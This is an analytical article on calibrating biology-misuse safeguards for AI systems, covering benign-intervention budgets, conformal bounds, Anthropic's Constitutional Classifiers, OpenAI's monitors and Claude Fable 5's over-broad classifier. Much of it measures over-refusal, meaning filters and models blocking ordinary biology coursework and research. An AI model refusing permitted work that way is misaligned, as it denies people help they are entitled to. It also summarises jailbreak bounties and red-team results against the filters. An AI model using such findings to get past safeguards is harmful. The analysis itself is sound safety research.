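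Tightening the limit on benign interventions from 20% to 10% also reduced the Claude moderator's selectivity behind Gemini 3.5 Flash from 59.6 points to 21.3. The Gemini moderator behind o4-mini failed the 10% limit because the upper bound on its benign intervention rate was 10.21%. That bound is consistent with a sample of 86 questions with none stopped, so losing four unreadable replies from the sample was probably enough to disqualify it.

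A sample of 90 is too small to certify very low rates. A provider with millions of ordinary users might want to keep benign interventions to 0.05%. Certifying that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 legitimate requests with none stopped, even for one fixed threshold and no correction for multiple comparisons. At a true rate of 0.05%, the chance of seeing no interventions in n requests is 0.9995^n, which falls to 0.05 when n is about 5,990.

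### Learn-then-test and conformal risk control

Mahato's procedure belongs to a family of methods that use a finite test sample to give a guarantee about future errors, for any classifier and any distribution of scores. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) developed the use of upper confidence bounds for this purpose in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They recommend the exact binomial bound, which Mahato uses, whenever the error is binary.

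*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds the limit. A threshold qualifies only if the data reject that hypothesis. The user may then choose any qualifying threshold, even by looking at the same data again, but the method gives no threshold if none qualifies. Mahato's procedure is learn-then-test with a Bonferroni correction.

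The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here. *Learn then Test* also describes fixed-sequence testing, in which the user tests thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, starting with the one most likely to qualify, and stops at the first failure. This requires no correction for the number of thresholds. Mahato's thresholds have a natural order because raising the threshold can only remove interventions. If testing started at 1.01 and moved down, with a correction only for the 24 pairs, a threshold could qualify with up to seven interventions on the same 90 questions under a 20% budget, instead of four, and with one under a 10% budget, instead of none. For the Claude moderator behind o4-mini, a threshold of 0.35 or lower would have qualified.

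A weaker guarantee allows many more stops. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, control the expected error, averaged over all the test samples that a user might have drawn. For yes-or-no errors their rule is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 90 questions, this rule allows 17 stops under a 20% budget and eight under a 10% budget. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that even this rule can leave part of the budget unused. But a university with a lucky sample could run well above its budget without knowing it. The theorem also assumes that the safest setting meets the budget on every request, which is false if a provider blocks even one legitimate question.

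*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests the stricter kind of guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and the sample is large enough. Neither condition clearly holds here. If a university's true benign intervention rate is 22% instead of 20%, some users lose a little more time, but using the strict bound to prevent this may halve the safeguard's selectivity. High confidence makes more sense if the limit is a public promise or an auditor will check it.

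Keeping false alarms low also means missing more threats. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in email screening, where the goal was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. With a threshold tuned in the usual way on a validation set, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of them. A conformal threshold, based on 2,000 legitimate emails, cut this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam that the system caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

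GPT-4o did so badly partly because it gave only ten different scores across the collection, so a small change in threshold could release a large block of emails. Averaging three runs produced 105 different scores and raised the catch rate to 73.2%. Mahato's moderators are also language models that write down a score, so the 22 thresholds may produce far fewer distinct results. For example, on o4-mini, the Claude moderator stopped five calibration questions at every threshold from 0.35 to 0.70 and none at 0.75.

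### The pass rule in Study 2

Study 1 was exploratory, so Mahato wrote down a rule for Study 2 and had it independently timestamped before collecting the data. The study paired Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three safeguards each. A pair passes if it meets three conditions:

- At least 95% of the planned results are present.
- The upper bound on its benign intervention rate is at most 20%.
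- The lower confidence bound on its selectivity is above zero.

Mahato measured benign intervention on LAB-Bench, using 106 questions to choose the threshold and 107 to test it. Mahato measured selectivity on RefusalBench's 47 matched sets. The study passes overall if at least two of the six pairs pass.

| Model and safeguard | Threshold | Bound on benign rate | Benign rate in test | Selectivity, in points (lower bound) | Result |
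|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gemini moderator | 0.00 | 14.3% | 3.7% | 51.1 (34.0) | Pass |
| Opus 4.5, lexical filter | 0.60 | 12.8% | 0.0% | 55.3 (38.3) | Pass |
| Opus 4.5, Claude moderator | None | – | 61.7% | 10.6 (2.1) | Over budget |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini moderator | 0.00 | 17.2% | 8.4% | 6.4 (−12.8) | Not selective |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, lexical filter | 0.00 | 14.3% | 0.9% | 2.1 (−17.0) | Not selective |
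| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude moderator | None | – | 80.4% | −72.3 (−87.2) | Over budget |

Two of the six pairs passed, which satisfied the study's rule, but none passed under the 10% limit. Both passing pairs were on Opus 4.5, where Anthropic's filter supplied all the selectivity, so they aren't independent confirmations.

A more basic weakness of the rule is that it checks the two rates on different questions. LAB-Bench questions rarely set off Anthropic's filter, but the lexical filter's path stopped 44.7% of the benign RefusalBench prompts and the Gemini moderator's path stopped 48.9%, both more than twice the budget. The rule used these prompts only to calculate selectivity, which stays high as long as the system stops even more of the dual-use prompts.

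The bound is calculated correctly, but a bound computed on LAB-Bench applies only to questions like those in LAB-Bench. Bates and colleagues state that the calibration data and the future data must come from the same distribution, and Mahato's proof assumes independent draws from a fixed one. If some of a university's questions resembled LAB-Bench and the rest resembled RefusalBench's benign prompts, the path with the lexical filter would exceed the limit on benign interventions once the RefusalBench-like questions made up about 45% of the total. A protein-design group would exceed the limit from the start.

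In a general formula from Bista and colleagues, a limit of α on false alarms weakens to α + ε when the population of legitimate inputs changes. Here ε is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the old and new populations in the probability of any event. For two very different sets of questions, ε can be close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Study 3 and the matched benign prompts

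In Study 3, Mahato measured both rates on the same set of pairs from BioCalibrate, a public dataset that matches benign biology questions with adversarially framed ones. Mahato used all 104 pairs whose labels call for answering the benign question and refusing the adversarial one. The two access paths that had passed Study 2 kept their thresholds, and both had to pass again with interventions on no more than 20% of the benign prompts.

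| Access path on Opus 4.5 | Adversarial prompts stopped | Benign prompts stopped | Upper bound on benign rate | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 92 of 104 | 31 (29.8%) | – | 58.7 |
| Provider and Gemini moderator | 92 of 104 | 42 (40.4%) | 51.8% | 48.1 |
| Provider and lexical filter | 95 of 104 | 31 (29.8%) | 40.9% | 61.5 |

Selectivity stayed positive, with lower bounds of 35.6 points for the moderator's path and 51.0 for the lexical filter's. Both paths still failed the 20% limit on benign interventions, and they would have failed even if the limit had applied to the observed rates instead of the upper bounds. The provider alone had stopped 29.8% of benign requests, so no threshold on either safeguard could have met the limit.

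The moderator's 11 extra benign stops all came from malformed replies, which count as interventions under Mahato's rule. Delivering those answers would have lowered the benign intervention rate on the moderator's path to 29.8%, still over the limit. The lexical filter did slightly better than in Study 2. It caught three of the 12 adversarial prompts that the provider had let through and stopped no additional benign ones, though three prompts are too few to establish that it works.

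No independent experts have confirmed BioCalibrate's labels. A language model expanded 30 handwritten questions into variants, which an automated process then checked. Still, at least 13 of the 31 benign prompts that the provider blocked would have to be mislabelled to bring the observed rate below 20%. The shared origins matter more for the confidence bounds, which treat the 104 pairs as independent even though some came from the same question. Mahato could not correct for this because the dataset doesn't record which question each pair came from.

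Mahato also tried to repeat the test on a model from a different provider, but the hosting service didn't have that model and the protocol didn't allow a substitute. The Study 3 result therefore covers only Opus 4.5 in August 2026.

### Who should set the budget, and for whom

A 20% limit on benign interventions is loose. If a system intervened at random on 20% of a user's benign questions, the user would have an 89% chance of at least one intervention in ten questions. At 2%, the chance would be 18%. Real interventions cluster by topic, so some users would see none and others would see many more than they would if interventions were random. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused fewer than 2% of BioTIER's benign prompts, so a tighter limit is clearly achievable, though usually with weaker protection.

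There is a good argument for letting the deployer set the limit on benign interventions. A university knows who its users are and how much a mistaken block disrupts their work, while a provider that serves everyone from schoolchildren to virologists can only guess. But the harm from a missed attack would fall mostly on people outside the university, who have no say in its limit. The provider may also see patterns of misuse across many customers that no single deployer could. In practice the provider decides first, because a deployer can't undo the provider's blocks. A sensible arrangement would be for the provider to publish its benign intervention rate for different kinds of biology, so that deployers could tell whether their own limit was achievable before they built anything.

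Whoever sets the budget should do so before seeing the results, since a limit chosen afterwards can always be one that the system meets.

The budget must also be defined over a population of requests, and the natural choice is those that the deployer's own users send. A fair sample of these is hard to collect. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate examples are rarely a random sample, because they come from cases that a system cleared or a person reviewed. In biology, an existing assistant's logs would have few questions from people who gave up after repeated refusals, and reviewers would find it easiest to confirm the least sensitive questions as legitimate. Both problems would make a system look less obstructive than it is.

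A limit on the overall rate of stopped questions does not protect every group of users, even if the sample represents all users perfectly. Virologists might make up 3% of a university's users and have half their questions stopped, yet add only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate if they ask as many questions per person as everyone else. Bista and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover subgroups. A separate limit for each group would solve this, but each group would need its own sample. With Mahato's correction, certifying a 5% limit takes at least 181 legitimate questions per group, with none stopped.

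Mahato's budget also counts a warning the same as a refusal, although a warning inconveniences the user much less. The method of Bates and colleagues can weight errors by severity. In their medical imaging example, missing a stroke counts far more than a minor mistake. A deployer could likewise count a refusal as 1 and a warning as 0.1, and limit the average. The exact binomial bound would no longer apply, but Bates and colleagues provide other bounds that would.

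### A fixed budget or the lowest expected cost

Instead of fixing a budget, a deployer could choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

cost = h × (hostile requests missed) + c × (benign requests stopped)

As before, h is the expected harm averted by stopping one hostile request, and c the harm done by stopping one benign one. For the invented classifier with thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, which screened 100,000 requests, ten of them hostile, the cheapest choice depends only on the ratio of h to c:

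| h ÷ c | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 170 | No filter |
| About 170 to 1,300 | Threshold of 0.8 |
| About 1,300 to 14,000 | Threshold of 0.5 |
| Above about 14,000 | Threshold of 0.3 |

The advantage of this approach over a fixed budget is that the threshold changes with h and c. If a new model could give an attacker much more help, h rises and the threshold should fall. A fallback lowers c, which also justifies a lower threshold. A budget of 5% would give a threshold of 0.5 in every case. Anyone who chooses that budget implicitly assumes that h is between 1,300 and 14,000 times c.

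The best threshold depends on h, which nobody knows. If a wrong block means ten minutes lost and an attack means a billion hours lost, the filter isn't worth having when the chance that a refusal prevents the attack is one in 100 million. The best threshold is 0.8 if that chance is one in ten million, 0.5 if it is one in a million, and 0.3 if it is one in 100,000. Informed people could easily disagree about such a probability by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to justify any row of the table.

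Rules that appear to avoid weighing missed hostile requests against interventions on benign ones still imply a relative weight. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each of its classifiers. One maximises Youden's J, and the other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. If ten in 100,000 requests are hostile, maximising J amounts to assuming that h is about 10,000 times c. Setting the threshold at the lowest harmful score puts no limit on what benign users might lose.

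A fixed limit on benign interventions needs no estimate of h, and a deployer can check it using only legitimate questions, which are plentiful and safe to share. Users can also hold the deployer to it. However, a safeguard that never intervenes will meet any limit that the provider's blocks don't already exceed, so Mahato adds a condition on selectivity.

Other researchers limit missed threats instead and then maximize usefulness. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for the moderator instructions that let the most benign requests through while keeping the missed-attack rate below a set limit. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, limit the share of unsafe items among those the system allows, and treat over-refusal as the lesser error. Across six datasets on moderation, safety and document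 ranking, simple threshold-setting methods exceeded the limit in about half of the cases the researchers could assess, while learn-then-test exceeded it in 7.8%.

This order of priorities seems right for a danger as serious as a biological attack, but both kinds of limit are hard to apply to such attacks. In the test sets that Messoudi and Mansar used for moderation and safety, 44% to 67% of the items were unsafe. If only ten in 100,000 biology requests are hostile, a system that allows everything has an unsafe share of 0.01% and would satisfy almost any limit of their kind. A limit on the missed-attack rate avoids this problem but requires a representative sample of hostile requests. Few are available, and attackers change their wording once a filter stops them, so future attacks won't come from the same distribution as the sample. Students have no such reason to change how they ask about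 vaccines, so a guarantee about benign requests is more believable than one about attacks.

For now, a fixed budget is probably a better rule for daily operation than calculating the threshold from h and c, but that calculation can serve as a check. A deployer that has chosen a 5% budget can work out the ratio of h to c it implies and ask whether anyone involved would defend that ratio.

### Separate budgets for verified users

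A single limit on benign interventions applies equally to strangers and biosafety officers. Marshall and colleagues propose giving verified scientists access to dual-use material, and the expected-loss calculation supports a different threshold for them. Suppose verification reduces hostile requests from ten in 100,000 to one in 100,000, and h is 5,000 times c for both groups. With the same invented classifier, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is 0.5 for unverified users and 0.8 for verified users. The benign intervention rate for verified users would fall from 5% to 1%, and unverified users would be no worse off.

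The case is even stronger if verified scientists lose more from each block, as someone in the middle of an experiment might. But h may also be higher for them, because a hostile person with laboratory training could do more with an answer than a novice. If h were ten times as high for verified users, this would cancel the tenfold drop in hostile requests, and the best threshold would be the same for both groups unless c also differed. Lighter restrictions would also make a stolen or borrowed account more valuable.

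Separate budgets could also lead to more blocked requests for people who can't get verified, such as students, independent researchers and scientists at institutions the provider doesn't recognise. Once professionals have their own access, the provider has less reason to keep blocks low for everyone else. It can guard against this by setting the public budget first and keeping it in place when it adds the verified tier.

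## Constitutional Classifiers and refusals in production traffic

A university can estimate its benign intervention rate from a few hundred questions, but only the provider sees all users' requests. Anthropic has published refusal rates on live traffic for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newest rate is 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Yet Claude models refuse about a third of the benign prompts in some biology benchmarks. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of live requests and the second is a share of the benign prompts in a benchmark.

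### How the classifiers learn from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of the content a filter should block and the content it should allow. Their published example concerns chemical weapons. The forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of fireworks. The allowed list also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, because this filter is meant to target only chemical weapons.

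A language model trained to help with anything then writes requests in each category and answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team paraphrases and translates the examples to make more, and adds harmless requests and replies collected from contractors. If the rules change, the team can generate new examples and retrain the filter without collecting data by hand.

The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole request. The output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If that estimate passed a threshold, the reply stopped. This let users read replies as they appeared, but the classifier had to base each estimate on only the text written so far.

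Adding examples generated from the allowed list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though the comparison classifiers also learned from a general pool of harmless text. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold to catch more attacks without blocking harmless requests.

### Three systems behind the 2025 figures

The paper reports results for three versions of the filter, and its best-known numbers come from different ones.

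| Version | Subject | Claude.ai traffic refused | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four weapon types | About 44% | Human testers, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more |
| Improved version | All four weapon types | About 1.74% | A sample of the human testers' earlier attacks |
| Chemical version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without the filter | Automated attacks |

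The human testers could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. None of them got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But they were attacking the prototype, which was far too strict to release.

The 0.38-point rise comes from the chemical version and amounts to 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The filtered system refused 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without a filter. The 1.74% figure is more relevant to biology because it comes from a version that covered biological weapons. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

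Much as Mahato did, Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for the chemical version to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. These limits included a rise of 0.5 points on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and a rise of 5 points on OR-Bench.

### Why a second stage can lower both cost and false alarms

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. Some attacks had worked because the request and reply each looked harmless alone. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers.

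The second step was a cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the large classifier on every exchange would use, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of it.

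The third step cut the extra computation for the first stage to almost nothing by reusing numbers the model already computes. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score for harmfulness. In an example using Google's open model Gemma 3, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. To keep one odd word from setting off the probe, Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens.

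In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. With c₁ near zero, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 of what the large classifier would use on all traffic, which agrees with the eightfold saving the paper reports. The final score for a suspicious exchange combines both stages, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

The second stage reduces false alarms. As an invented example, suppose the first stage flags 98% of hostile requests and 5.5% of benign ones, and the second stage refuses 95% of the flagged hostile requests and 1% of the flagged benign ones. Together, the stages refuse about 93% of hostile requests but only 0.055% of benign ones. As with the first tier on ChatGPT agent, a false alarm at the first stage has little effect on the user.

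A second check that can only overrule refusals will also overrule some correct ones, so by itself it reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. To improve on both, the second stage has to be better than any filter the provider could afford to run on all traffic. This is feasible because the second stage reads only one exchange in 18. Combining two kinds of evidence also helps. The probe and the separate classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and averaging their scores caught more attacks at the same refusal rate.

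The provider still has to set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack, which sends more traffic to the stage that uses the most compute.

### What the comparison of four systems supports

Cunningham and colleagues compare their own version of the older system with each of the three steps:

| System | Relative compute overhead | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
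|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The new system's compute overhead is 3.5% of the last generation's, a large and well-supported saving. If the last generation added about 23.7% to the model's compute, as the 2025 filter did, the new system would add about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

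The evidence on false alarms is more mixed. Most of the fall in refusals came with the exchange classifier, before there was a second stage. The cascade kept the refusal rate low with much less compute, and adding the probe raised the rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. This may be because the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though the paper gives no figure for the difference. The four systems also guarded different models at different times, so small differences between their refusal rates may reflect differences in traffic.

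In its announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point figure from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%.

The improvement in robustness is plausible, but the last row of the table is based on a single serious vulnerability. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous generation and one in 198,000 against the production system. At the previous rate, they would have expected 3.7 in 198,000 queries and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The team also changed the bounties and half of the target questions between the earlier and later tests. No tester found an attack on the production system that answered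 all eight questions at that level of detail.

### From all traffic to biology

The 0.05% is a share of everything people asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, and most of that presumably had nothing to do with biology. Requests for poems and spreadsheet formulas count in the denominator although the filter has almost no reason to stop them. If biology makes up a share b of all requests and bears every refusal, then

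refusal rate within biology = overall refusal rate ÷ b

Anthropic hasn't published b with these results, so the following shares are invented:

| Biology's share of requests | Refusal rate within biology |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 25% |

These are upper limits for each share, since some refusals must be about chemistry or nuclear physics. But refusals cluster within biology, so a virologist could face a much higher rate than a student of plant ecology.

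The 2025 paper contains a real example of the same effect. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical filter on four sets of text:

| What the filter screened | Stopped by the filter |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations on any subject | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% |

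The first two figures count only refusals beyond those the model would have made anyway. The same filter rarely obstructs general traffic but often obstructs advanced chemistry questions, at a rate nearly 70 times higher. The paper attributes the high rate on GPQA to the classifier's limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness.

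A filter that refused a third of protein-design requests could therefore still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, if those requests made up no more than 0.15% of traffic, or about one in 670. That seems quite possible, since few people design proteins. The figures can't be compared much more closely, because the benchmarks tested other Claude models some months later, and Anthropic may have changed its filters in between.

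An overall rate is still worth publishing because it shows how often the public runs into the filter, and live traffic provides the thousands of requests needed to measure such a low rate precisely. But a biologist deciding whether to rely on Claude needs the rate for requests like their own, and can't work that out from the overall rate.

### Refusals without labels

Production requests, unlike benchmark prompts, aren't labeled as benign in advance, so a refusal in production isn't necessarily an error. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic calls the same figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which assumes that the refused requests were harmless.

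If attackers are rare, the assumption is nearly right about the users. Suppose that 10,000 of a million requests concern biology and that, as before, ten in every 100,000 biology requests are hostile. Then one biology request is hostile. The filter refuses 500 of the million requests, so if all 500 concern biology, at least 499 come from people who mean no harm.

Some of the 499 refusals may still be correct by the provider's own standard. A curious, harmless user may ask for exactly the kind of detail that the constitution forbids, and a filter that blocks the request is working as its designers intended. Whether the constitution forbids too much is a separate dispute, like the one over dual-use prompts in RefusalBench.

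Anthropic could estimate what share of refusals break its own rules by having experts label a random sample of them. About 400 refusals would be enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Missed attacks are much harder to count this way because they are hidden among the 99.95% of requests that the filter let through.

The published rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a company runs a new filter on live traffic, usually without acting on its results. This avoids one distortion. Users who are refused often rephrase and try again, so one misjudged question can be recorded as several refusals.

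### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also screens ChatGPT agent's traffic in two stages, but its first stage flags content about biology, while Anthropic's probe flags attempts to get around the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the monitors cover all of the agent's traffic and check the user's messages, the calls to external tools and the final reply.

Recognising biology is probably easier than recognising danger, so a topic classifier in the first stage should miss less of the harmful material. But the second stage then has to separate harmless from harmful biology by itself.

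OpenAI's figures for that second stage, a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, come from a deliberately hard test set. Converting them into a benign intervention rate requires the share of dangerous examples in the set, d:

B = recall × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × [d ÷ (1 − d)]

B would be about 46% if half the examples were dangerous and about 11% if a fifth were. Neither figure would apply to ordinary biology users, because most of their questions are much easier to classify. Anthropic's 0.05% and OpenAI's 0.647 therefore can't show which company's filter blocks more legitimate work.

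OpenAI also reviews accounts. It scans conversations for possible violations of its usage policies and uses the threat taxonomy to select accounts for human review. Automated systems and specialists in biological threats then identify users who are trying to create such a threat. OpenAI bans these users, tries to stop them returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. A pattern across many conversations can reveal more than a single blocked request does. A working virologist might produce a similar pattern, which is one reason to offer vetted scientists separate access. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives them detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug research that is available only to trusted organisations.

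OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, again combines model refusals, monitors and later detection of misuse. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. The card scores the model's own responses to biology prompts, without the monitors:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
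| Severe-risk prompts handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use prompts handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign prompts not needlessly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Needless refusals rose from 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% with Astra, while unsafe responses to severe-risk prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. OpenAI calls the rise in needless refusals a slight regression. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so it isn't simply more cautious. The test prompts include synthetic examples and material from testers as well as production data, so 2.2% isn't an estimate for live traffic.

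Astra's refusals can also differ between users. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on in high-risk situations, including for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. With that boundary on, the model scored 97.7% for safe responses on a wider range of dual-use prompts. The table of biology refusals gives no benign score for this setting, so readers can't tell how often the model would refuse harmless requests from a scientist flagged by mistake.

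The larger gap in the Astra table is that it leaves out the monitors. In Wang and colleagues' tests of agents, OpenAI's filters produced nearly all of the refusals on its systems, so a model could needlessly refuse 2.2% of benign prompts while a filter blocks far more.

Anthropic's paper reports refusals on real traffic, but doesn't break them down by subject or estimate how many were mistakes. OpenAI's reported recall, precision and model scores all come from chosen test sets, so they don't measure the share of live biology requests that its safeguards stop.

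Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI says it holds back details that could help people get around its safeguards, and Anthropic also left parts of its method out of the 2025 paper. But the risk of helping attackers hardly justifies withholding the share of legitimate biology requests a company refuses, since an attacker could do very little with one percentage for each broad field of biology.

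## Claude Fable 5 and the narrowing of its biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Two months later it narrowed the classifier, and by its own count biology fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The change made Fable 5 far more useful to students and patients but helped professional biologists much less. The published figures don't measure how it affected the detection of dangerous requests.

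### Why biology started out almost closed

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class, a tier of Claude models above Opus. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Fable 5 has the full safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and is available only to vetted organisations.

Earlier Claude filters blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at practical scientific work. In its August post on the revised safeguards, Anthropic added that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' judgement, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological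 and chemical weapons programmes.

Anthropic started with a very broad classifier because its researchers were still working on one that could separate risky research from everything else. The company says that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people who never ask about biology. This is a reasonable defence. A student whose question went to Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, missed out on an improvement but still got an answer from the model she would probably have used the day before.

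Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but put the average at less than 5% of sessions. This figure, like the 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, is an average over all subjects, so the rate in biology could be much higher. It also counts each session once, no matter how many of its requests go to the weaker model.

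### A test with exam questions

An outside test in June gave a better idea of what biology users faced. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is an unsigned, unreviewed write-up of the test on the website seconds0. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, choosing the first 15 in each of eight subjects. The tester gave both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and told them to reply with only the letter of the answer.

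| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0 of 120 |

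The blocked questions included ones about natural selection in giraffes, how cells get energy from electrons, and how long muscles take to replenish a fuel after intense exercise. Since Opus 4.8 answered every question, the blocks must have come from safeguards specific to Fable 5.

The headline figure of 36% means little by itself because it depends on how many unrelated subjects the tester included. In the four subjects that deal with biology, chemistry or medicine, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. Without virology the share is 71%, so in this small sample the classifier blocked ordinary coursework about as often as virology, the subject most relevant to misuse.

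The write-up emphasizes that high-school biology did worse than virology, but with 15 questions each, this could easily be luck. Only four of the 30 questions got through, and if both subjects had the same underlying rate, all four would fall in one subject about 10% of the time. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject rather than a random sample, and each ran only once. The main finding is still believable, because Anthropic later said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

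The test measured how often the classifier fired, not what a typical user saw. Blocked questions in the test returned errors citing Anthropic's usage policy. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code instead passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and noted the switch in a separate log. The difference may be because the tester ran each question as a separate automated command. For anyone running several agents together, an error was worse than a weaker answer because one error could halt the whole job, according to the write-up.

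### What changed in August

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten its constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

Anthropic says that narrowing the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products in its own testing. It expected the largest benefit for teaching and for everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom. It also expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet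 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the new version still fires on all the dual-use requests that the old one caught, and people asked about the same things in both periods, those requests would have made up at most 15% of the biology fallbacks after launch. The other 85% or more would have come from questions that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version of the model, describes the same figure more narrowly. It says the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests caused 70% of the original fallbacks and research requests caused the rest, an 85% drop in the first group alone would reduce the total by only about 60%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions.

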